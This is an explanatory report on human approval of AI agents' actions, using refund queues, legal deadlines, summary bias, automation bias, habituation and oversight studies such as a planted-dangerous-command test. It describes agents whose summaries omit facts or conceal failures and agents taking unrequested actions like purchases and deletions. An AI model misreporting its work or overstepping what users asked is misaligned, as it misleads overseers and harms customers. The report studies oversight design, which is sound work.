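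AWS warns that an agent can stall indefinitely if reviewers are unavailable and the wait has no time limit. Even a short wait can cause trouble if the program is badly designed. An agent on Amazon's hosting service has to keep answering automatic health checks, and it may stop answering them if it does nothing but wait for the approver. The service then ends the session after 15 minutes, which is shorter than the mean wait in the example with one approver.

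Even if a firm passes unanswered requests to a second approver, that person may not answer either, so the firm still needs a default.

If the shop refuses unanswered requests by default, it turns down good customers, and if it pays them by default, it pays some bad requests. In the break-even example, 2% of requests are bad and the shop recovers a quarter of bad payments, so paying an unanswered $400 refund loses $6 on average. Refusing it loses $49, because 98% of these customers were due the money and each wrong refusal costs $50. On these figures, refusing by default is cheaper only for refunds above about $3,270. If a wrong refusal costs the shop as much as the refund itself, paying by default is cheaper at any amount, as long as most requests are good.

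These calculations assume that unanswered requests are no worse than others, but approving them by default could change that. Customers might learn that the shop pays whatever it hasn't reviewed by Monday, and dishonest ones would then file claims on Friday night. They could also send many claims at once to keep the approvers busy. If more than one in seven unanswered $400 requests were bad, refusing them would be cheaper.

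A reasonable compromise is to pay unanswered requests only when they are small and the customer's running total is low, and to keep blocking the rest while the shop looks for a reviewer. The agent should tell customers whose requests are blocked that the shop hasn't decided yet, so that they don't take the delay as a refusal.

### Legal deadlines

Some firms have a legal deadline for refunds, which limits how long a request can wait for approval. In the US, airlines have to refund passengers when they cancel or significantly change a flight and the passenger doesn't accept an alternative. The US Department of Transportation's *Refunds and Other Consumer Protections* (2024) gives them seven business days for credit card payments and 20 calendar days for other payments. Airlines have to issue the refund automatically, without waiting for the passenger to ask.

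Congress has written the same time limits into law, as the US Department of Transportation's *Final Rule on Refunds and Other Consumer Protections II* (2024) explains, so the department can't extend them just by changing its own rule. According to the law firm Cozen O'Connor's *DOT Signals Deregulatory Shift for Aviation Consumer Protection*, the department plans to reduce the regulatory burden by changing which flights count as cancelled. Under the department's *Notification of enforcement discretion*, it also isn't enforcing the refund requirements for flights that only have a new number and operate without a significant change or delay. Neither step changes the time limit for a refund that an airline owes.

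Seven business days is usually nine to 11 calendar days, so a US airline that relied on Stripe's 14-day expiry could break the law while the refund still appeared as pending. Automatically refusing the refund after a week without an answer, as in the DBOS example, would be no safer, because the passenger would still be entitled to the money.

In the EU, Regulation 261/2004 gives airlines seven days to reimburse passengers who choose a refund for a cancelled flight. New rules for tickets bought through travel agents and booking platforms will apply from 23 October 2027. *Was sich 2027 bei Fluggastrechten in der EU ändert* (aero.de, 2026) reports that member states gave their final approval in November 2026. Passengers will have to receive their money within seven days, or within 14 if the intermediary paid the airline from its own funds. In the 14-day case, according to *Airlines face tougher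 refund rules as EU Parliament backs sweeping travel reforms* (The Brussels Times, 2026), the airline has seven days to repay the intermediary, which then has seven more to repay the passenger. A booking platform that adds an approver at this second stage has to fit both the review and the payment into those seven days.

A separate reform of compensation for delays and cancellations takes effect on the same date. The Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026) records the reform's adoption on 13 July 2026.

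The imaginary coffee machine shop would face a different EU deadline. Under the Consumer Rights Directive, if a customer changes their mind about an online purchase within the cooling-off period, the shop must refund them within 14 days of being told. It can hold the money until it has the goods back or the customer proves they have sent them. A firm with such a deadline should store the due date with each request, review the most urgent first and set its own time limit several days before the legal one.

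### What delay costs

Most customers have no legal deadline for a goodwill credit or a discount, but they may still object to waiting. In *Using instant refunds to improve online return experiences*, Martínez-López, Feng and colleagues (2022) asked members of a Chinese online survey panel to imagine returning a purchase. Some read about a shop that refunded them instantly and others about one that didn't. Instant refunds made people more satisfied with the experience. They had no significant effect on whether people intended to return goods, which is some reassurance for shops that fear fast refunds will encourage more claims. However, people may behave differently when their own money is at stake, and the experiments provide little evidence about dishonest customers.

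Evidence on actual purchases is consistent with this. According to an article from the Reverse Logistics Association (2018), a trade body for companies that handle returns, customers whose returns were processed quickly increased their later purchases much more than others did. A long delay might eliminate that increase. The comparison doesn't prove that speed caused the difference, since slow returns may involve more disputes or more awkward products.

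Both sources cover the whole process of returning goods, which often takes days or weeks, so they aren't evidence that a 16-minute wait for approval drives customers away. A card refund can take several days to reach the customer's account anyway. The 16 minutes may matter more to a customer in a live chat. For most refunds, though, the shop should worry more about requests that wait all weekend than about the average weekday wait.

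Slow approval can also raise the prices an organisation pays. *The allocation of authority in organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) describes a field experiment with the government of Punjab in Pakistan. Procurement officers bought everyday goods such as pens, and officials from another office had to approve the spending. According to VoxDev's summary of the experiment, *Autonomy* (2020), officers had paid between 3.5 and 115 rupees for pens worth 25.

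The experiment gave some officers more autonomy by limiting the documents that approvers could demand and letting the officers spend part of their budget at their own discretion. These officers paid 8–9% less for comparable goods. Offering other officers bonuses for getting good value had little effect on prices on average.

The results depended heavily on the approver. Autonomy cut prices by about 15% where approvers tended to delay, while the bonuses worked better where approvers were more effective, saving about 6%. Autonomy may have lowered prices because suppliers charge more when they expect to wait for their money, though officers with less paperwork may also have had more time to look for a good price.

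The experiment changed the officers' autonomy, not the approvers' speed. Slow approvers may have been worse in other ways, so the 15% doesn't measure the cost of delay. A customer waiting for a refund also can't raise the price, as a supplier can. The experiment is still a warning for firms that judge approvers only by the bad payments they stop. The Punjab approvers were supposed to protect public money, but on average the government paid less when the approvers had less power to hold up a purchase.

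## How the agent's case summary shapes the decision

Giving approvers less to read can shorten the queue. They usually get a summary of the case, and the agent that proposed the refund usually writes it. An approver who reads only the summary has to judge the proposal from the agent's own account.

### A $400 claim in three lines

Suppose the coffee machine request reaches the approver like this:

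> The customer's coffee machine arrived with a cracked water tank.
> A photo confirms the damage, and the order is within the 30-day return window.
> I recommend approving a full refund of $400.

An approver with other requests waiting would probably approve it. The full case file contains four records:

| Record | Contents | Refund that seems due after reading it |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Customer paid $400; delivery on 3 June, damage reported on 19 June | $400 |
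| Photograph | A cracked tank with limescale inside | $400, with some doubt |
| Policy clause | If only a replaceable part is faulty, the shop pays for the part, here $45. For a full refund, the customer must return the machine. | $45 |
| Earlier refunds | $45 credit on 8 June for a cracked tank on this order | $0 |

The order record supports the summary. The photograph is less conclusive, because limescale takes time to build up and the tank may have cracked during use. Under the policy clause, the customer isn't due $400 while they still have the machine, and the shop has already paid for a new tank through the earlier credit. So the approver should refuse the request and offer a full refund if the customer sends the machine back.

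The agent restated as fact the customer's claim that the machine arrived broken. The word "confirms" is also misleading, because a photograph of a crack can't show when it happened. But even an approver who read the summary carefully would not discover the $45 credit. The same three lines would also fit a customer who had already returned the machine and was due the full $400, so an approver who saw only the summary couldn't tell the two customers apart.

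### How models change what they summarise

Language models often change the tone of a text when they shorten it. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models summarise 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 news interviews. Another model classified each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The two classifications differed in about 22% of cases, though complete reversals between positive and negative were rare. About 6% of the summaries resembled the opening of the source noticeably more than the middle. In a refund case, a summary that favours the opening might keep the customer's initial complaint and omit a later mention of a credit.

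The published version, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa et al., 2025), reports higher figures of 26% for changes in tone and 10% for emphasis on the opening. The models were mostly small and are now old, so a current agent may distort less.

These changes can affect what readers do. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, the same researchers asked 70 people to read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. Of those who read the summaries, 84% said they would buy the product, compared with 52% of those who read the originals. The researchers had picked summaries with extreme changes in tone, so a typical summary would probably have a much smaller effect.

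Human writers also slant their summaries, but perhaps less than models do. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compared news summaries from 27 models with human-written ones. The models' summaries often had more framing, meaning emphasis and omission that steer how a reader interprets events.

A model can also alter the facts themselves. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had models rewrite US consumers' financial complaints in 36 styles and told them to preserve every fact. Two other models compared a sample of the rewrites with the originals. One flagged 3.3% of the sampled rewrites as containing a change that could reasonably affect the outcome, and the other flagged 11.7%. The gap suggests that even careful checkers disagree about which changes matter. A summary is riskier than a rewrite because the model has to leave things out.

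Priest also had AI systems decide what remedy each complaint deserved. Two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time, depending on the system. The agent's recommendation may therefore depend partly on how the customer writes, and the approver won't see that in a summary.

Wording seems to affect the outcome of real complaints too. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, analysed more than 1.1 million US financial complaints and estimated that using a language model to write a complaint raised the chance of a favourable outcome by 6.9 percentage points. A plain summary could help customers who write badly, since the approver would read every case in the same style. Priest tested something similar by rewriting all complaints in one standard style before AI systems decided them. This removed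 most of one system's small gaps between education levels and between social classes, but it reversed two gaps in another system and did not make individual decisions more consistent.

An agent may also misreport its own work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research on agents whose reports conceal failures. If the coffee machine agent failed to open the refund history, its summary might not mention earlier refunds, and the approver could easily assume there were none.

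### Summaries in asylum cases

The UK Home Office has tested AI case summaries in asylum decisions, which are much weightier than refund decisions. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a tool that summarises interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. Officials with the tool logged 334 cases, and a comparison group logged 95. Those with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%. The summaries didn't point to the relevant passages in the transcript, and some officials said this meant the tool saved them little time.

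Technical specialists checked all the summaries before officials saw them and removed 9% for inaccuracies or missing information. The Home Office later reviewed a sample of decisions and found similar quality in both groups. This is mildly reassuring about good summaries, but it isn't evidence about bad ones, because the specialists had removed those. Even after this screening, 23% of users weren't fully confident in the summaries they received.

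If 9% of the imaginary shop's summaries were flawed, its approver would see about 11 flawed summaries a day among the 120 refunds above $200. The shop could have someone check every summary against the file first, but that would use up the time the summaries were meant to save. Refund files are much shorter than asylum transcripts, so summaries of them would probably contain fewer errors and save less time.

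The asylum tool was still being piloted in March 2026, judging by a minister's written answer to Parliament (Norris (2026), in *Asylum*). Three barristers have argued that the Home Office's use of such tools may breach its duties on procedural fairness, data protection and equality, according to EIN, an immigration law website. A shop owes its customers much less, but they too may be unable to correct the summary because they never see it.

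None of the officials interviewed felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions. That is weak evidence, because people can be poor judges of what influences them.

### What people read first

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, asked 278 people to rate four products, including a camera and a dog leash, on a five-point scale. Participants read the product description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews or four actual reviews, then the other. They rated the product after each step. The researchers made some summaries positive and others negative, and had some contradict the reviews.

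Summaries had more influence when people read them before the reviews. They then moved people's opinion of the product towards the summary by about 0.9 points on average, compared with about 0.4 points when people read them afterwards. Reviews had much the same influence in either position and could override a first impression from the summary. When the two conflicted, people moved further towards the reviews.

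Many participants didn't notice the effect. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful than the summary, even though the summary had changed their rating more.

For refunds, reading the original records can undo the effect of a misleading summary. But participants in the experiment had to look at the reviews, whereas an approver can skip the file. They also had nothing at stake, and the question of whether they liked a camera had no right answer.

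Moving the agent's summary down the page may not reduce its influence much. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results about debated health issues. Readers' attitudes shifted towards the stance the AI summary took. The shift was slightly larger when the summary was at the top of the page than in the middle, but placement had no clear effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported. In both placements, the summary was visible among the other results. An approver's screen could instead withhold the summary until the approver has opened the records.

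### Explanations and source links

Firms may want agents to explain their proposals more fully so that approvers notice mistakes. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations help in this way, with 308 people. Each answered eight factual questions, such as whether lungs or skin contain more water, with help from a fictional AI that was wrong half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

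| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Mean time when it was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 63 seconds |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 65 seconds |
| Source links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 74 seconds |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 78 seconds |

The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, which helps explain why participants agreed so often with wrong answers. Explanations made participants agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and made them more confident in their answers even when the AI had misled them. A refund summary is an explanation of this kind, so a longer and more persuasive one could lead the approver to miss more of the agent's mistakes.

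Adding links to an explanation reduced agreement with wrong answers by about six points and slightly increased agreement with right ones. Participants took 13 seconds longer when the AI was right and 23 seconds longer when it was wrong. Only about a quarter of them clicked any link, so the benefit might be larger if people had to look at the source. Links could also backfire, because an approver might trust a summary for having links without opening any of them. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people take citations as a sign of accuracy.

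Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, the AI claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants relied less on the AI when its explanation contained a contradiction. Three examples are thin evidence, but they suggest that showing plain figures beside the agent's conclusion could help approvers spot errors. For example, an approver might well question a proposed $400 refund if the card also showed a policy limit of $45.

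### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

The approval card could also hide the agent's recommendation until the approver has chosen to approve or refuse. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this kind of design in 2021, along with other ways to make people think before they accept an AI's suggestion. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that people in their study relied less on wrong suggestions than they did with ordinary explanations, but often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. Later findings are mixed, and *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that in some studies such designs may have increased automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking.

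People who decide before seeing the AI's answer tend to stick to their own. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake hotel reviews. People adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right and they were wrong, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong.

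Confidence may explain part of this. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 cases, from only 27 people, in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. The odds of switching to the AI's answer fell by 42% with each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale, after allowing for whether either answer was correct.

Deciding first should therefore protect an approver's correct refusals, but it would also preserve many mistaken ones. Suppose the shop's approver, working only from the records, would refuse 60% of bad requests and 5% of good ones. Among 120 refunds a day, they would make about 1.4 correct refusals and 5.9 wrong ones. They then see that the agent recommends payment. If they changed their mind as often as the people in Berger and colleagues' data, they would withdraw 2.0 of the 5.9 wrong refusals and 0.3 of the 1.4 correct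 ones.

With the earlier figures of $50 for a wrong refusal and a 25% chance of recovering a bad payment, the shop would gain $100 from withdrawing wrong refusals and lose $86 from withdrawing correct ones. Revealing the recommendation afterwards would therefore make little difference overall. The result could easily change in practice, because the AI in these datasets was right only 77% of the time. An approver who knew that 98% of the agent's proposals were good might defer to it much more often.

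### What to put on the approval card

Each of these designs takes up the approver's time, which costs 50 cents a minute. The shop can compare that cost with the savings from the bad payments the design might stop. For a $400 refund, if 2% of requests are bad and a quarter of bad payments are recoverable, raising the catch rate by one percentage point saves an average of 6 cents per review. The 13 seconds for links comes from Kim and colleagues, and the other times are assumptions.

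| Design | Extra time per review | Extra cost | Rise in catch rate needed to pay for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key records copied from the order system | 10 seconds | 8 cents | 1.4 points |
| Links to sources | 13 seconds | 11 cents | 1.8 points |
| A stated case against paying | 15 seconds | 13 cents | 2.1 points |
| Hidden recommendation, so that a full review replaces a 30-second glance | 3.5 minutes | $1.75 | 29 points |

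In the experiment, links reduced mistaken agreement by six points. If they reduced mistaken approvals by as much, the savings would easily cover the cost of the approver's time. With a single approver, they would also raise the mean wait from 16 minutes to about 23.

Hiding the recommendation adds little work if the approver already reads the file, but much more if it turns a quick glance into a full review. The catch rate can rise by 29 points only if the records usually contain the deciding facts. The shop could reserve this design for its largest refunds, where stopping each additional bad payment saves more money.

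Copying records directly from the order system seems the best place to start, because the agent can't reword or omit them and the approver doesn't have to search for them. Software developers who supervise coding agents seem to have a similar need. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that they often understood an agent through what they could see and review themselves. The researchers recommend making important actions easier to review. In a shop, that should mean showing a short list of records rather than the whole file, since the approver could overlook one old credit among 40 lines of order history.

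A stated case against paying is harder to get right. If the agent writes it, it will omit whatever the agent missed. An agent that overlooked the $45 credit might list only a minor objection, such as the 16 days between delivery and the complaint, and the approver could become more confident as a result. Fixed rules can produce some objections more reliably by checking for earlier concessions on the order and comparing the proposed amount with the policy limit. These warnings should appear only when a check finds a problem, or approvers will soon learn to skip them.

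In the coffee machine case, the shop could have avoided the mistake by putting two lines above the agent's summary: "Earlier concessions on this order: $45 for cracked tank, 8 June" and "Maximum refund unless machine returned: $45".

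## Why approvers stop scrutinizing

A warning at the top of the approval card helps only if the approver reads it. People approve without reading for at least three reasons. One is automation bias, too much trust in the machine's suggestion. Another is habituation, a weakening response to something seen repeatedly, such as dozens of approval cards in a day. An approver may also skip a check deliberately, because the agent is usually right and checking takes effort.

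The shop would lose the same $400 in each case, but the remedies differ. A better card might reduce automation bias, and shorter or more varied shifts might reduce habituation. If approvers skip checks because the checks almost never find anything, they may be right to do so, and the shop should consider raising its threshold.

### Trusting the machine over the evidence

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed studies of people who work with automated aids. Automation bias led people to make errors of commission, in which they followed bad advice, and errors of omission, in which they missed a problem because the aid didn't point it out. The approver in the coffee machine case could make both errors at once by following the agent's recommendation to pay $400 and overlooking the $45 credit that its summary left out.

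Both beginners and experts showed the bias, and so did teams. Training and instructions didn't prevent it, so a memo telling approvers to be careful will probably achieve little. The review also found that people who supervise a machine stop watching it closely when other tasks compete for their attention. Simple practice didn't cure this complacency.

People can show automation bias even when they have only one task. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, suggests that the difficulty of verifying a machine's output may contribute, and describes the evidence on time pressure as mixed. It also gives a strict measure of the bias, the number of cases where someone first reaches the right answer and then switches to the machine's wrong one. This would include an approver who reads the file, correctly decides to refuse, and then approves on seeing the agent's recommendation,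 but not one who never opened the file, because they had no first answer to change.

Disagreeing with a machine can also take more work than agreeing with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably.

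Approval cards can easily create the same imbalance. If a shop requires a written reason only for refusals, the approver can approve a $400 refund with one click but has to write a sentence to refuse it. The shop could ask for a brief reason either way, perhaps by having the approver select the record that supports the decision.

### When skipping the check makes sense

An approver who has seen the agent be right 98 times out of 100 has correctly learned that it is usually right. Suppose the shop's agent improves until only 0.5% of its proposals are bad, and the shop can still recover a quarter of bad payments. An approver who caught every bad request would then save an average of $1.50 on a $400 refund, but the review would cost $2. The shop would save money if the approver approved requests without reading them, and would save more if it removed the approval step.

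At the original 2%, the same perfect review would save $6, so the shop would want the approver to read the file. The approver might still prefer not to, because reading it takes effort and the shop bears the loss from a mistake. A manager who praises quick work gives them another reason to approve without reading.

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, models this choice for recruiters who get advice from an AI system. Let P be the probability that a candidate is good, given the AI's advice. A right decision is worth 1 to the recruiter. A careful check costs C and always reveals the right answer. The recruiter will check only if

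C ≤ P ≤ 1 − C

because outside that range the chance of a mistake is smaller than the cost of avoiding it.

Suppose C is 0.1. If the AI's advice leaves a 20% chance of error, the recruiter checks and makes no mistakes. If a better AI leaves an 8% chance of error, the recruiter trusts it and is wrong 8% of the time. The better AI leads to worse decisions, although it saves the recruiter some work. Errors disappear again only as the AI approaches perfection. Dell'Acqua argues that the same tension remains when checks are imperfect, as real ones are.

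For refunds, the model implies that when 2% of requests are bad, approvers will check only if avoiding the effort matters less than 2% as much to them as getting the decision right. That condition is hard to meet for someone with 120 cases to get through.

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged whether 44 job applicants had enough mathematical ability for an interview. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills, so the researcher knew each applicant's real score. Some recruiters had no AI. Others had AI advice that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always, and they knew how accurate theirs was. They practised on the first 12 applications with feedback and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

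Recruiters with the 75% accurate AI spent longer on each application and opened more of its sections than those with the 85% accurate AI. They were also less likely to follow the AI's advice and judged applicants more accurately, though the difference in accuracy was statistically significant only on a scale that also factored in their confidence. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the benefit from the weaker AI.

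Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculated from the results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the stronger one. The stronger AI would have scored 85% alone, so recruiters lost more than ten points by overruling it. Collins concludes that firms should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

Collins also points out that the instructions described one system as having performed "very well" and the other only "well", so the accuracy figures may not have caused the difference. Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the results on time and effort.

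The effort result matters more for refunds. If an AI that is wrong 15% of the time leads paid professionals to relax, an agent that is wrong 2% of the time gives approvers even more reason to. The shop shouldn't use a worse agent to keep its approvers attentive, because most refunds never reach an approver, and the extra mistakes in those would go through unchecked.

### A planted danger among routine prompts

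The largest direct test of approvers comes from software development. Claude Code, an AI agent from Anthropic that writes and runs programs, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers did coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study measured.

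Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command. The share who stopped it was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

That decline looks like habituation, but it compares different people, since each tester saw only one dangerous command. Testers who clicked through prompts quickly may also have been more likely to reach the fiftieth. A bigger problem with habituation as the main explanation is that about 83% of the dangerous commands would still have got through if every tester had been as alert as testers were early on. Some testers may have brought habits from their ordinary work, and others may have cared little about a project that wasn't theirs.

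Anthropic ran the same commands past auto mode, an automated check that uses a language model to decide whether an action is safe. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The counts that Anthropic published give the full comparison:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The automated check let 116 commands through, and the testers stopped only six of those. Human approval on top of the check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. If a shop had a similarly effective check on refunds, its approver might add very little, unless they had information that the check didn't use.

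Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. It didn't report how often the check blocked harmless commands in the experiment, which makes the 89% harder to judge. The testers also weren't protecting their own files, and they might have looked more carefully at a command that could delete their own work.

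In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because if 2% of the shop's requests were bad, a perfect approver would still approve 98%. The rate is more worrying given that most testers approved the planted commands, all of which they should have refused.

Claude Code users do push back on plans, rejecting 39% of those it presents. A rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous, since the user may just want something different. But plans come up less often than commands, and users have opinions about them. Approvers might think more about a refund if they had to enter how much the customer was due, with the agent's figure hidden, instead of only choosing yes or no.

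According to Anthropic, 62% of users had either turned off permission checks or told the software to stop asking about a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Refund approvers usually can't turn off approval requests themselves, but they can press their manager for a higher approval threshold or broader standing approvals.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose between the two, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

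### Code reviewers over seven months

A session lasts hours at most, but a refund approver may do the job for years. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who reviewed code that AI agents had written for public software projects in the first seven months of 2025. Each person reviewed at least ten proposed changes, for a total of 11,429 reviews. The study split each person's reviews into ten groups, from earliest to latest.

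| | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Reviewers became more willing to approve and wrote 22% fewer comments on particular lines of code. Those whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. Yu and colleagues think the best explanation is habituation under a growing workload.

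In January, reviewers approved 30.7% of the agents' code changes and 37.8% of human-written changes in the same projects. By June, they approved the agents' changes about ten percentage points more often than people's, so they hadn't simply become more lenient about everything.

However, the agents may have improved, as their makers updated them during 2025. Better code deserves more approvals and needs fewer comments, so the fall in comments doesn't rule this explanation out. Yu and colleagues found that approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done and that the date had little separate effect, which counts against a general improvement in the agents. But the people on a project may also have learned which tasks to give an agent, which would have improved its code as they gained experience. Records of faults in the approved code would help settle the question, but the dataset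 doesn't contain them.

The median time between a change's submission and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. This is more likely because changes waited longer in a queue than because reviewers thought harder, but the data don't include reading time.

A follow-up weakens the case for habituation. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) measured the quality of the same reviewers' comments, including how varied the wording was, how often they referred to specific pieces of code and whether they asked for something to be done. None of these measures clearly declined. Approval did rise, but only slightly, from an average of 30.5% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.6% in the second, and 28% of reviewers became less approving.

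Reviewers commented less often, but their comments were about as concrete as before. They may have approved some changes with little scrutiny and still examined others properly. They were far from rubber-stamping, since even in the latest group they withheld approval from more than half of the changes.

### Whether fewer requests bring more care

If repetition wears approvers down, they should refuse more bad requests when the system asks them less often. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this on a small scale with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the 18 actions the agent proposed, seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

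One group had to approve or deny all 18 actions, and it blocked about 60% of the seven unrequested ones. For another group, a model approved eight safe actions and left the other ten for participants to decide, including all seven unrequested ones. This second group blocked only 54% of the unrequested actions, even though it had fewer prompts to review and should have refused most of them.

A third group set rules in advance for spending, messages, deletions and private data. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. This comparison is weaker because participants in the third group saw only the actions their rules sent back, and because Yan added people to this group later without random assignment.

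Participants spent only about two minutes making decisions over the whole day, which is probably too short for fatigue. The result suggests that people can approve too easily without being tired. Some also changed their minds when a concrete request arrived. Participants in the third group received 56 requests for things they had earlier said the agent should never do, and they approved 24 of them.

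People may have given other approvals because they agreed with the action. In the group that saw every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many people would welcome, while only 21% let it announce the trip publicly. Similarly, a refund approver may read the whole case and still approve a $20 goodwill credit outside the policy because it seems kind.

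Developers who use coding agents describe the same mix of fatigue and selective attention. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, about a third of the 107 people who answered questions on permissions said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth said they approved by default. The true shares are probably higher, because few people like to admit carelessness. But 77% said they looked harder at requests to change or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. Approvers who know which refunds are risky may likewise check those more closely, but this fails when a bad request looks routine.

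### Alarms that nobody answers

Medicine has had this problem for longer. Clinicians' software warns them about drug interactions, overdue tests and other risks, and they override many of the warnings. Clinicians may pay less attention as they get more warnings, especially if most are unimportant. If so, the number and usefulness of the warnings may affect attention more than how long someone has been seeing them.

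Tired clinicians override alerts that warn against their decisions, but tired approvers accept what the agent proposes. The warnings on a refund card, such as a note about an earlier credit, are closer to medical alerts. If the same warning appears on every refund to a loyal customer, approvers will learn to override it.

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, extends the hospital comparison to AI agents. In remarks reported by The Next Web, Brandwine describes a nurse who responds to every alarm on the first day, but responds less after weeks of false ones and eventually misses a real emergency. Brandwine calls this "normalization of deviance", in which people take a shortcut, nothing bad happens, and the shortcut becomes the usual way to work. Brandwine argues that people who approve agents' actions start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job".

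Amazon's alternative is to hold the person who deployed an agent responsible for what it does, even if nobody approved the individual steps. Amazon's logs record which employee an agent acted for, and fixed rules prohibit the most destructive actions. With a refund agent, the support manager who set its limits would be responsible for its bad payments.

Brandwine's argument rests on experience and analogy, and Amazon has a commercial interest in agents that run without constant interruption. The analogy fits refund work in one respect. Approvers seldom hear about the bad requests they pay, because customers who receive too much money have no reason to complain, but refusing a good request may bring an angry reply within the hour. Approvers therefore learn to say yes, even if their experience gives them a false picture of how many bad requests they miss. The shop could correct this by telling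 them about bad payments it finds later.

### When more reviews stop fewer bad payments

If approvers tire, a shop could send them more cases and catch fewer bad ones. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this with a set of 125 actions by coding agents, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. A language model scores the risk of each action, and those above a cut-off go to a human reviewer. After ℓ reviews, the reviewer's chance of stopping a dangerous action is

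r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews before fatigue begins. With a capacity of 25, the simulated reviewer catches everything for the first 25 reviews and then loses two percentage points with each additional one. After 65 reviews, the catch rate reaches 20% and stays there.

If the system sends the reviewer too few actions, dangerous ones go ahead unseen. If it sends too many, the reviewer tires and approves them. The fewest get through somewhere in between:

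| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan's simulation involved no human reviewers, and its result follows from the fatigue curve Turan assumed. The simulated reviewer starts the day making no mistakes, unlike Anthropic's testers, and the formula doesn't let the reviewer recover after a break. Turan presents the simulation as a reason to run a study with people and considers the pattern more meaningful than the percentages.

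Suppose the refund shop's approver follows a similar curve, catching half of the bad requests in the first 50 reviews of the day. The catch rate then falls by one percentage point per review until it reaches 10%. If the 120 refunds above $200 arrived in random order, the average catch rate would be about 33%, and the approver would stop about $318 of the $960 in bad requests.

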